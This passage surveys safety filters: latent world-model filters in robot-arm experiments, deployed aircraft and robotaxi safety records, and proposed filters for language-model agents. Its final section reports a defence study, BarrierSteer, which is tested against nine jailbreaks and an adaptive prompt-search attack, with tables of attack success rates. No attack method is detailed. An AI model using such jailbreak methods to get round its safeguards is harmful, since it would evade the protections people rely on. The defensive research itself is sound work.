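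UNISafe's result with the unseen failure region also depends on the unfamiliar places being the dangerous ones. The researchers kept the failure region out of the recordings, so avoiding unfamiliar places meant avoiding failure. In the task with an obstacle in the middle, driving off the map was unfamiliar but safe. To keep the filter from forbidding this, the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the penalty there during training. A robot learning from images alone doesn't have its true position, and many unfamiliar places in an ordinary building are harmless.

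The simulator also labels every failure correctly, using a definition that the researchers chose in advance. Without that definition, there would be no true safe set to compare the filter with. These tests therefore cannot measure how a filter handles a failure that nobody thought to define.

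## Robot-arm experiments on spilling, toppling and overheating

Nobody can compute the true safe set for an object like a bag of sweets, so researchers who test latent safety filters on such objects count how many runs end in success, in failure or with the task unfinished. The unfinished runs matter because a filter could prevent every spill by freezing the arm. All the trials below use a physical or simulated Franka robot arm with one or more cameras.

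### Toppled blocks and spilled sweets

In a simulated task by Nakamura and colleagues, a robot arm has to lift a green block that has a red block close on each side. The arm may touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but a run fails if either falls over. The main controller learned the task by reinforcement learning with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still learned to lift the green block in ways that knocked the red ones down. The world model learned from this controller's runs and from 200 demonstrations by a person steering the arm remotely, some of them unsafe.

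Without a filter, the arm toppled a red block in 36% of 50 runs with randomly placed blocks, and completed the task in the rest. With the latent filter, it toppled one in 20% of runs and again completed the task in the rest. The researchers also tested a filter that overrides any action whose estimated probability of failure exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, 28% of runs failed and 4% remained unfinished. Tightening the limit to 5% reduced failures only to 22% and left 70% of tasks unfinished. Because the counts are small, chance could account for part of the difference between 18 failures without a filter and 10 with the latent one.

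For the physical trials with an open bag of Skittles, the researchers recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 lifts with one. They also built a deliberately poor controller. It imitated 100 demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed on the inside so nothing could fall out.

Without the filter, this controller spilled sweets from an unsealed bag in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the bag's contents in the fourth. A better controller, trained on 100 careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it. The researchers counted only runs in which the arm had gripped the bag.

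Fifteen runs are too few to measure a spill rate precisely. Four spills in 15 are compatible with a long-run rate between about 11% and 52%. The improvement is less doubtful, because if the filter had no effect, a difference this large in its favour would occur by chance only about once in 75 such experiments.

The researchers then replayed a recorded unsafe lift with bags absent from the training data. The filter prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with plain and peanut M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, although with the plain ones it began to intervene before the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, while the transition model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The failure to avoid was still a spill, but the dynamics had changed, as they had on the slippery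 road.

These trials measured spills but not how often the poor controller lifted the bag with the filter on. Nakamura and colleagues measured both in later trials of their latent barrier filter. They ran a controller trained on safe and unsafe demonstrations 20 times from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, it spilled sweets in 37 of the 60 runs and lifted the bag safely in the other 23. A switching filter prevented every spill but left the bag on the table in 37 runs, so safe lifts stayed at 23.

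The latent barrier filter also prevented every spill, and the arm lifted the bag safely in 48 runs. This result depended on the gentler failure classifier described earlier. With an ordinary classifier, the barrier filter left as many tasks unfinished as the switching filter. The 12 unfinished runs with the gentler classifier all began from the same position, where the filter's corrections sometimes moved the arm into situations that the controller's demonstrations did not cover.

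From one of the three positions, the controller never spilled anything even without a filter, so only the 40 runs per filter from the other two positions tested whether the filter prevented spills. A filter that failed 7% of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 40 runs without a spill.

### Collapses missing from the recordings

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe, which treats disagreement among its networks as a failure, on a simulated stack of three blocks. The arm had to pull out the middle block and leave the top one resting on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 runs of the main controller, including both successes and failures.

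The main test used 1,000 random starting positions and a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Further tests used a controller that imitated 200 safe demonstrations, and blocks of varied size, weight and friction. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Blocks and controller | Result | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, reinforcement learning | Failed | 41 | 30 | 20 |
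| | Unfinished | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Standard, imitation | Failed | 44 | 51 | 15 |
| | Unfinished | 4 | 7 | 28 |
| Varied, reinforcement learning | Failed | 52 | 49 | 22 |
| | Unfinished | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Varied, imitation | Failed | 58 | 62 | 31 |
| | Unfinished | 25 | 20 | 31 |

With the imitation controller, the plain filter increased failures, possibly because its corrections led to situations absent from the controller's 200 demonstrations, as in the trials with the bag. UNISafe reduced failures in every test but intervened much more often. In the main test, it overrode the controller about 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the plain filter.

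Recordings of failures were useful even though UNISafe can avoid unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues trained another filter on only 1,500 successful runs, so every failure counted as unfamiliar. In the main test, 28% of that filter's runs failed.

In the physical test, the arm had to remove a block from a Jenga tower and place it on top without causing a collapse. The researchers recorded 480 successful runs, 90 failures and 150 runs of random movements that did not touch the tower. They then replayed 50 command sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the plain filter and in 8% with UNISafe, even though the researchers had given the plain filter a stricter threshold to compensate for its inflated safety values.

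A replay sends both filters the same recorded commands, including the dangerous ones, regardless of how the tower responds. It does not show whether the arm could complete the task. A controller that watches the tower would react to each correction and might try another dangerous move. In the simulated tests, where the controllers did react, UNISafe's failure rate was between 15% and 31%, so the 8% does not estimate how often a robot playing Jenga would fail.

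The blocks also stood in nearly the same arrangement in training and testing. Seo and colleagues say their model cannot reliably protect a tower arranged entirely differently, though it can detect that the arrangement is unfamiliar. They therefore added a rule that stops the arm if the networks' predictions differ too much even for the safest action. In demonstrations, the filter kept working when the target block had a new colour, but stopped the arm when the scene looked very different from the training images.

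### Hidden weight, sudden throws and late images

Cameras cannot show everything that affects how an object moves. In another simulated task, by Seo and Bajcsy, the arm picks up a block with a second block on top, then tilts the lower block so the upper one slides onto a third. The upper block's weight, friction and bounciness vary between runs, and the robot is not given these values. The world model was trained on about 3,000 runs.

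With a controller trained by reinforcement learning, 54% of runs failed when there was no filter, and the same share failed with the plain latent filter, which averages over the possible outcomes. Seo and Bajcsy's calibrated filter, which uses the worst plausible outcome instead, reduced failures to 19% and left 8% of runs unfinished. With an imitation controller, 42% of runs failed without a filter, 40% with the plain one and 24% with the calibrated one. A risk-sensitive filter had a lower failure rate with this controller, 19%, but the arm completed the task in only 13% of runs. In trials with a physical arm, the calibrated filter reduced failures from 44% to 13%.

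In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal made the world model wrong on purpose. Their simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The training data were 3,000 scripted runs, including 1,286 failures. The researchers compared the plain latent filter, UNISafe, ACoFi and their own filter, which becomes more cautious when the world model's predictions differ from what the cameras then show.

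Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and completed about as many tasks as the others. They then changed the time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, or gave the world model images that were two or four steps old. With these disturbances, their filter completed the most tasks safely. UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the arm stalled, because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar and handing control to the safety controller. The researchers' filter also left more tasks unfinished than it had under normal conditions. They attribute this to the main controller, which was not trained to resume a task after an intervention.

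In the physical trials, the arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and any throw that missed the bin counted as a failure. The world model learned from 350 successful and 150 failed runs. For each of three conditions, Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws with each of the four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

Under normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the replayed commands jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the prediction-error filter prevented many. When the world model received images that were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, the prediction-error filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

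The delayed images violated the assumption that the controller has the true state. Each old image still looked normal, so the predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed. But the prediction error stayed high throughout the run and rose sharply when the dustpan began to tilt, because the commands no longer matched what the old images showed. UNISafe did not stall in these trials, but they were replays, which could not have shown stalling.

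Cao and Bansal's trials at Stanford University provide a partly independent check on the other arm studies in this section, which all come from Andrea Bajcsy's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The check is only partly independent because Bansal co-wrote the 2019 navigation study with Bajcsy. Cao and Bansal trained their own versions of the plain filter and UNISafe, and found that both could prevent failures in tasks the filters' inventors had not chosen. They also observed the stalling. But in all these comparisons, including Cao and Bansal's, the researchers who proposed the most successful filter also chose the tasks and set up the competing filters.

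### Hazards the robot cannot see or foresee

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested physical examples of the two gaps described earlier. In an *estimation gap*, the robot cannot tell whether it is failing now, and in a *prediction gap*, it can recognise a failure but not foresee it.

To create an estimation gap, the researchers had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. Wax above 72°C counted as a failure, and a thermal camera measured the temperature. Ordinary colour images give only indirect clues, such as visible melting. The researchers measured how much an observation reveals about safety with

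I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y),

where X is the observation and Y is the label, safe or unsafe. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about the label and 1 if it settles the question. They estimated it by training a simple classifier on the encoded observations.

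The estimate was 0.22 for colour images and 0.80 for thermal ones. Ordinary accuracy would have hidden much of this difference. The classifier labelled 87% of the colour images correctly, but mainly because most of them were safe. With the safe and unsafe classes weighted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The world models learned from 180 recordings of a person raising and lowering the pan. In the trials, the main controller held the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it before the wax overheated. The filter that used colour and thermal images did so in all 20 trials. The filter that used only colour images lifted the pan in 3 of 20. It often took over before the wax reached 72°C, but its safety controller then left the pan on the hotplate.

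In a vehicle simulation, one filter learned this behaviour. The vehicle starts in a hot zone and overheats if it stays too long, but colour images show the damage only after it leaves. A filter trained only on colour images kept the vehicle in the zone, where no image would show a failure, and the vehicle overheated. A filter that also had thermal images drove the vehicle out in time.

The researchers then trained a third world model for the wax task. It received only colour images, but during training it also had to reconstruct the matching thermal images. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. Learning to reconstruct thermal images did not make the colour images more informative, and the estimate for this encoder was only 0.15. But the model became better at predicting whether a sequence of actions would overheat the wax. Its F1 score for predictions 16 steps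 ahead was 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary colour model and 0.99 for the model that received thermal images.

The filter had therefore learned which action to take, but its timing was still imprecise. Without the thermal camera, it took over at an average of about 67°C, and this temperature varied by several degrees between trials. With the camera, it took over later, at about 71°C, and much more consistently.

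The experiment on the prediction gap used an opaque bottle that was either empty or contained rice. More than five grains outside the bottle counted as a spill. Colour images showed spills clearly, with an estimate of 0.96, but did not show whether the bottle contained rice before it tipped. A touch sensor on the gripper's finger provided some of that information. The world models learned from 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle.

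Kim and colleagues first let the arm tip a full bottle 50 times without intervention. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20%. The model with touch sensing did so for only one. They then used these spills to calibrate both filters so that each would accept at most about 12% of the sequences that lead to a spill. To meet this target, the colour-only filter had to reject any sequence with a predicted spill probability of 2% or more, while the filter with touch sensing could use a limit of 24%.

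Each filter then ran 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the filter allowed the arm to pour.

| Bottle | Colour images only | Colour images and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14 | 14 |
| Empty | 18 | 60 |

With a full bottle, both filters allowed a spill in 7 of 50 runs, which is close to the target. Calibration therefore limited the number of spills even when the robot could not predict them. Pouring from an empty bottle was harmless, but the colour-only filter allowed it almost as rarely as pouring from a full one, because it could hardly distinguish full bottles from empty ones. Raising its limit would have allowed more harmless pouring but also more spills. The hidden block in the maze experiment in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* caused the same problem.

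The researchers could diagnose and reduce these gaps because they already knew what information was missing. They knew that temperature mattered, so they added a thermal camera, which provided the safety labels for the wax images. Someone with only colour images would not have had those labels and could not have measured the estimation gap. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such gaps are harder to find in more complex environments, where nobody controls what the robot can observe.

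In all the arm trials, the researchers chose the hazard in advance and trained the world model on recordings that included it. They counted only that hazard as a failure. If the arm had lifted the bag without a spill but crushed the sweets, the run would have counted as a success.

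## Records of deployed aircraft and vehicle systems

Aircraft and vehicle systems in service also depend on a model of motion and a definition of failure, and they operate in conditions that no experimenter chose. Most of them do not compute a reachability value function or a barrier function, and robotaxi companies publish little about their software. Their records therefore provide evidence about the two methods' assumptions but do not directly test the methods.

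### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter jets

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. To prevent such crashes, the US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Defence Blog describes the manoeuvre as a 5g pull that begins at the last instant.

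The design resembles the switching filter with a simple backup controller. It uses a model of the aircraft's response to predict the recovery, and its failure region is the ground. The system deliberately takes over late, because pilots need to fly low and manoeuvre hard. Air Combat Command requires it to do no harm, not interfere, and prevent collisions.

Intervening this late leaves little room for error in the model. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s loses about 210 m of height in a 5g pull-out, not counting the height lost while rolling upright. If it could manage only 4g, it would lose about 280 m, so it would hit the ground if the system waited until 210 m to start the pull-out.

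Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. In some of these cases, there is little doubt that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports one that the aircraft's head-up display recorded on video. These counts do not give a success rate, because they leave out any flights in which the system acted too late or not at all.

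The laboratory also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities come from flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, it could prevent about 73.5% of all F-16 fatalities. Nearly all of the rest come from accidents outside its failure region, such as mid-air collisions, for which the Air Force has developed a separate system. Auto GCAS also relies on a terrain map, and a new mast missing from that map would not trigger a recovery.

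### Advice to airline pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the collision-avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. It directs pilots to climb, descend or avoid doing either. It relies on a table of scores computed in advance from a model of how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, whereas reachability analysis is based on the worst case. The calculation penalizes near-collisions heavily and alerts lightly, so the table balances safety against unnecessary alarms.

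The failure region is simple. A near-collision means that two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, examined a development version of the table, using their own model of the encounter. They assumed that:

- the system knows both aircraft's positions and velocities exactly;
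- the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed;
- the pilot's own aircraft does not turn;
- the pilot starts to follow the advice within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of g, or within three seconds and at a third of g when the system strengthens earlier advice.

They used these assumptions to derive the positions from which each piece of advice prevents a near-collision, and checked the proof with a theorem prover. They then compared the proved regions with the table's advice at about 649 billion points. With a three-second pilot delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice was provably safe or no provably safe advice was available. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice failed the test although a provably safe alternative existed.

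In one of these counterexamples, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and approaching at 180 feet per second. One aircraft is 1,200 feet below the other and climbing at 50 feet per second, while the other descends at the same rate. If neither changes course, the climbing aircraft will be about 1,000 feet above the other when they meet. But the table gives the climbing aircraft's pilot an advisory not to climb. That aircraft levels off after gaining about 155 feet, the other descends about 1,110 feet, and they pass within 70 feet of each other vertically. The researchers traced the problem largely to the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers then began improving that estimate.

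Many of the counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. When *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) allowed for such corrections, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot behaviour. Both of these figures are for the same table and the longest delays. The lower figure applies if the pilot hardly changes vertical speed before complying. The higher figure applies if the pilot might accelerate at up to half of g, and might also exceed the advised acceleration by more.

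The conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so a counterexample does not prove that a crash would happen. Passing the test does not prove that the whole system is safe either, because the comparison did not cover values between the table's points, sensor errors or turning aircraft. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer later extended the proofs to an intruder that may change course, treating the encounter as a game.

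Pilots do not always follow a system's advice as a model assumes. Jeannin and colleagues cite the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, where the older collision avoidance system and an air traffic controller gave conflicting advice and one crew followed the controller.

### Assumptions about other drivers

A car also needs a model of the people around it. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, states this model as a set of limits. For two cars travelling in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

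d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes up to ρ seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than B. The first three terms give the distance that the car behind needs, and the last gives the distance that the car in front covers before it stops.

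If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 29.4 m. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, it decelerates faster than B. The car behind would then need a gap of 54.4 m to avoid a collision, and with only 29.4 m it could hit the wreck at about 16 m/s.

If its assumptions hold, RSS aims to keep an automated car from causing a collision, though the car could still be in one that it did not cause. Assuming larger limits would cover more behaviour but require larger gaps between vehicles. The wider disturbance bounds discussed earlier involve a similar tradeoff.

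IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that developers using any safety model, not only RSS, must consider about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, such as how fast they move, how hard they brake and how long they take to respond. It leaves the numerical values to developers and regulators, so two cars can both follow the standard and keep different distances.

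### A safe manoeuvre in the wrong situation

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m while trying to pull over. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from an engineering consultancy.

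The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian and the other car before either collision. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predictions of their paths were consistent with a collision between them, but the software did not account for that possibility. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Braking then would have avoided the collision, but the robotaxi sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at about 30 km/h.

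The car's collision-detection software then registered an impact on the side of the car, although the pedestrian was underneath it. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over, a maneuver designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" out of traffic. It reached 12 km/h before its spinning wheels triggered a fault response that stopped it. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 30 m. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as a person's.

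The software's state omitted the person under the car, so it started to pull over, which can be a sensible response to a minor side impact but was dangerous here. A safety filter with the same false state and backup manoeuvre could have made the same mistake, even with a perfect model of the car's motion. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission before moving again, because its recent data included evidence that it might have hit someone.

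After the October incident, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023. Cruise stated that the updated car would have remained stationary in that incident, according to *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing report of the investigation by the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The engineering consultancy had found no hardware or software fault. Koopman also notes that Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

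### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has issued recalls involving more familiar hazards. Its engineers surely knew about school buses, floods and roadworks, but had not anticipated every way the software would mishandle them.

In December 2025 the company recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The failure region therefore has to include passing the bus while its signals are active, as well as hitting it, and the state has to include the signals.

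The next recall covered 3,791 Waymo vehicles and concerned flooded roads. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car encountered an impassable flooded stretch on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road may slow but not stop after it *detects* a lane that may be impassable. Better detection alone would not fix this defect. The NHTSA report also records that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim measure.

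Failures at roadworks were harder to fix. The Washington Times (2026) lists six entries into construction zones around Phoenix in April, five of them on one day, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first is an error in the estimated state. The second is an error in ranking hazards, which can occur even when the software has recognised the zone.

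Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and resumed it in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Problems recurred when three cars entered a closed construction area on Route 101 and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic by hand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It was still developing a remedy for the closed-lane recall.

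Waymo said the Route 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. A filter whose failure region contained only collisions might have let the cars drive through an empty closed lane, even though workers could have been around the next bend.

These cases do not show that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling. A system can have a low average crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one uncommon situation.

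### What safety standards ask for

Restricting cars to better weather or ordinary streets changes their *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they are meant to work safely. Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety filter's guarantee also has such a domain, set by the filter's assumptions about the system and its surroundings.

*Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) compares safety filters with the requirements of industrial standards. ISO 26262, for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is inadequate, as in the Cruise collision. Developers who follow it keep looking for unknown dangerous scenarios and refine the specification as they find them, but this process cannot ensure that they find them all. The standards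 also require a vehicle to detect when it is leaving its operating domain and fall back to a minimal risk condition. Cruise's pullover shows that the fallback needs a separate check that it suits the situation.

Hess and colleagues express the risk from a hazard as a product:

risk = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃.

R is how often the hazardous behaviour occurs, P₁ is the probability that it leads to a critical event, P₂ is the probability that the system cannot control that event, and P₃ is the probability that severe harm follows. Developers must show that their product is below an accepted limit. A safety filter mainly reduces P₂. In theory the filter can reduce P₂ to zero, but only if every assumption of the safety proof holds.

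For example, if hazardous behaviour occurs once in 10,000 hours, with P₁ = 0.1, P₂ = 0.5 and P₃ = 0.2, severe harm occurs once in a million hours on average. A filter that cuts P₂ to 0.01 reduces this rate by a factor of 50. But if the failure region omits the harm in one critical event out of ten, P₂ stays at 0.5 for those events. The average P₂ is then 0.059, and the rate falls by a factor of only about 8.5. Even a filter that worked perfectly on the other nine events could reduce the rate by no more than a factor of ten.

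A filter can still contribute to certification. Several standards and technical reports recommend monitoring learned controllers and intervening when they leave their intended limits, and a filter does both. Assessors can also examine its safe set as an explicit claim with written assumptions. Hess and colleagues expect that one proof could cover a family of similar scenarios and so reduce testing, which might otherwise require hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Nobody has measured how much effort this would save, and certifying the safe set may take as much work as validating the controller. Developers must also identify the hazards and define the operating domain by other means before they can begin the proof.

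## Proposals and tests for language-model agents

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A language-model agent also acts through its text, for example by clicking on a web page, buying goods or advising a driver. Several research groups have tried to build safety filters for these systems. Like a robot's safety filter, these filters need an accurate model of the system and a defined failure region.

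For a language-model agent, the state can be the conversation so far, the contents of a web page or the condition of a computer, together with whatever matters about the people involved. Part of the dynamics is simpler than any robot's, because when a model adds a token, the new text is the old text plus that token. It is much harder to predict what people will then do with the text. The failure region is also harder to define, because no distance formula can determine whether a conversation has harmed someone.

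### A conversation as a game

Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot tells the child to take a bowl, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. A filter that predicted this would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

They argue that control theory and generative AI each have what the other lacks. Control theory can work out how an action now leads to a failure later, but its models of people are rigid and hand-made. Generative AI has learned rich representations of language and behaviour, but has no mature method for analysing how its outputs and people's responses affect each other over time. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose running the reachability calculation on the AI's own latent state z, with the person in the role of the opponent:

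V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of min over u in U(z) of E[V(z′)] }.

Here a is the AI's output, u is the person's response, z′ is the next latent state, and E averages over what the AI might observe next. U(z), the set of responses the designer allows for, works like a disturbance bound. If U(z) contained everything a person could do, the child could microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot said, and no state would be safe. Bajcsy and Fisac let the designer exclude some behaviour, such as harmful actions by people who know the consequences. The guarantee then covers only people who behave as the designer assumed.

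Bajcsy and Fisac define failure as the violation of a critical need, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin. Designers could write some of these needs down as rules, and a language model could supply others from common sense. Users could state their own, such as an allergy, or the AI could infer them from a user's behaviour. To illustrate, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explained how to make popcorn, and asked whether the user might have come to harm. GPT-4 replied that the bowl might not have been microwave-safe.

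Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem guarantees that the system stays out of states that the AI itself assesses as failures. A chatbot may insult someone without detecting the effect, and the theorem would not cover that harm. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, learned filters will offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare but catastrophic events.

### A guardrail trained on consequences

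Most guardrails for language models classify text and block whatever looks unsafe. Blocking can itself be dangerous, for example when the model is steering a car towards an obstacle. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland, Bajcsy, Fisac and colleagues built ReGuard, a guardrail that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one.

ReGuard is a one-billion-parameter version of Llama that works as a switching filter. It learned to score actions by trial and error in a simulator, using the discounted safety Bellman equation.

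In the main test, a simulated car had to pass two round obstacles and reach the end of a track. The model received a text description of the scene and chose to steer left, right or straight on. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each system succeeded or failed when it did all the steering. The first row is for a reference controller that received the car's true state instead of text.

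| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Model trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

ReGuard had trained on this track for 66 hours, while the GPT models had only a prompt. Newer models may also steer better. ReGuard detected danger less reliably than these results suggest. It identified only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery attempt would fail, and wrongly classed the rest as recoverable.

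Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, an existing guardrail, to predict whether the next action would cause a collision. It had the lowest failure rate because it stopped the simulation whenever it detected danger, an option a real car at speed does not have. The car reached the goal no more often than without it. Pairing LlamaGuard with a good recovery controller hardly helped, because it often detected danger only after the car could no longer avoid a collision.

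In a second test, an agent had to bring a shopping cart's total below a $50 budget before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the small Llama model without safety training succeeded from five, but eight carts are too few to rank the systems.

In the third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% when the driver had no particular personality, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so this test measured only whether ReGuard could persuade the driver to follow it.

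In all three tests, a simulator supplied the dynamics and the researchers wrote the failure margin, such as the budget minus the cart's total. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and note that many agent tasks lack a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful.

### Filtering the next token

Barrier methods for text mostly work on single responses. Miyaoka and Inoue (2025), in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models*, place a filter between a language model's predictions and the choice of the next token. If x is the text so far and x + t is the text with token t added, the filter permits t only if

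h(x + t) ≥ γ h(x),

where γ is between 0 and 1. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that, among all distributions that obey the condition, this one is closest to the model's original predictions by a standard measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence. With γ = 0.8 and h = 0.5, the next token may lower h to 0.4 but no further, and the one after that to 0.32.

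Miyaoka and Inoue want to generate positive text, so they define h as an existing sentiment classifier's score for "positive" minus the larger of its scores for "negative" and "neutral". Because the model of how text grows is exact, h cannot become negative as long as at least one token passes at every step. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the classifier, which was trained on complete texts and may misjudge partial sentences. The filter could also reject "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" after the first three words. Their remedy is to check several tokens at a time.

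### Steering the model's internal state

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies the barrier condition to hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token. Human annotators or automatic classifiers label whole responses as safe or unsafe, and every hidden state in a response gets that response's label, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response are labeled unsafe. A neural network learns barrier functions from these examples, and a formula shifts any hidden state that breaks the condition.

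In the filter's dynamics model, the filter can freely set the change from one hidden state to the next. Tran and colleagues use this approximation for one step at a time and do not claim that it describes a whole response.

They trained the barriers on nine jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers, and tested them on harmful requests that were not in the training data. They also tested the barriers against an adaptive attack, absent from training, which searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

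| Model | Nine attacks, no filter | Nine attacks, filter | Adaptive attack, no filter | Adaptive attack, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70 | 53 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74 | 20 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72 | 2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62 | 25 |

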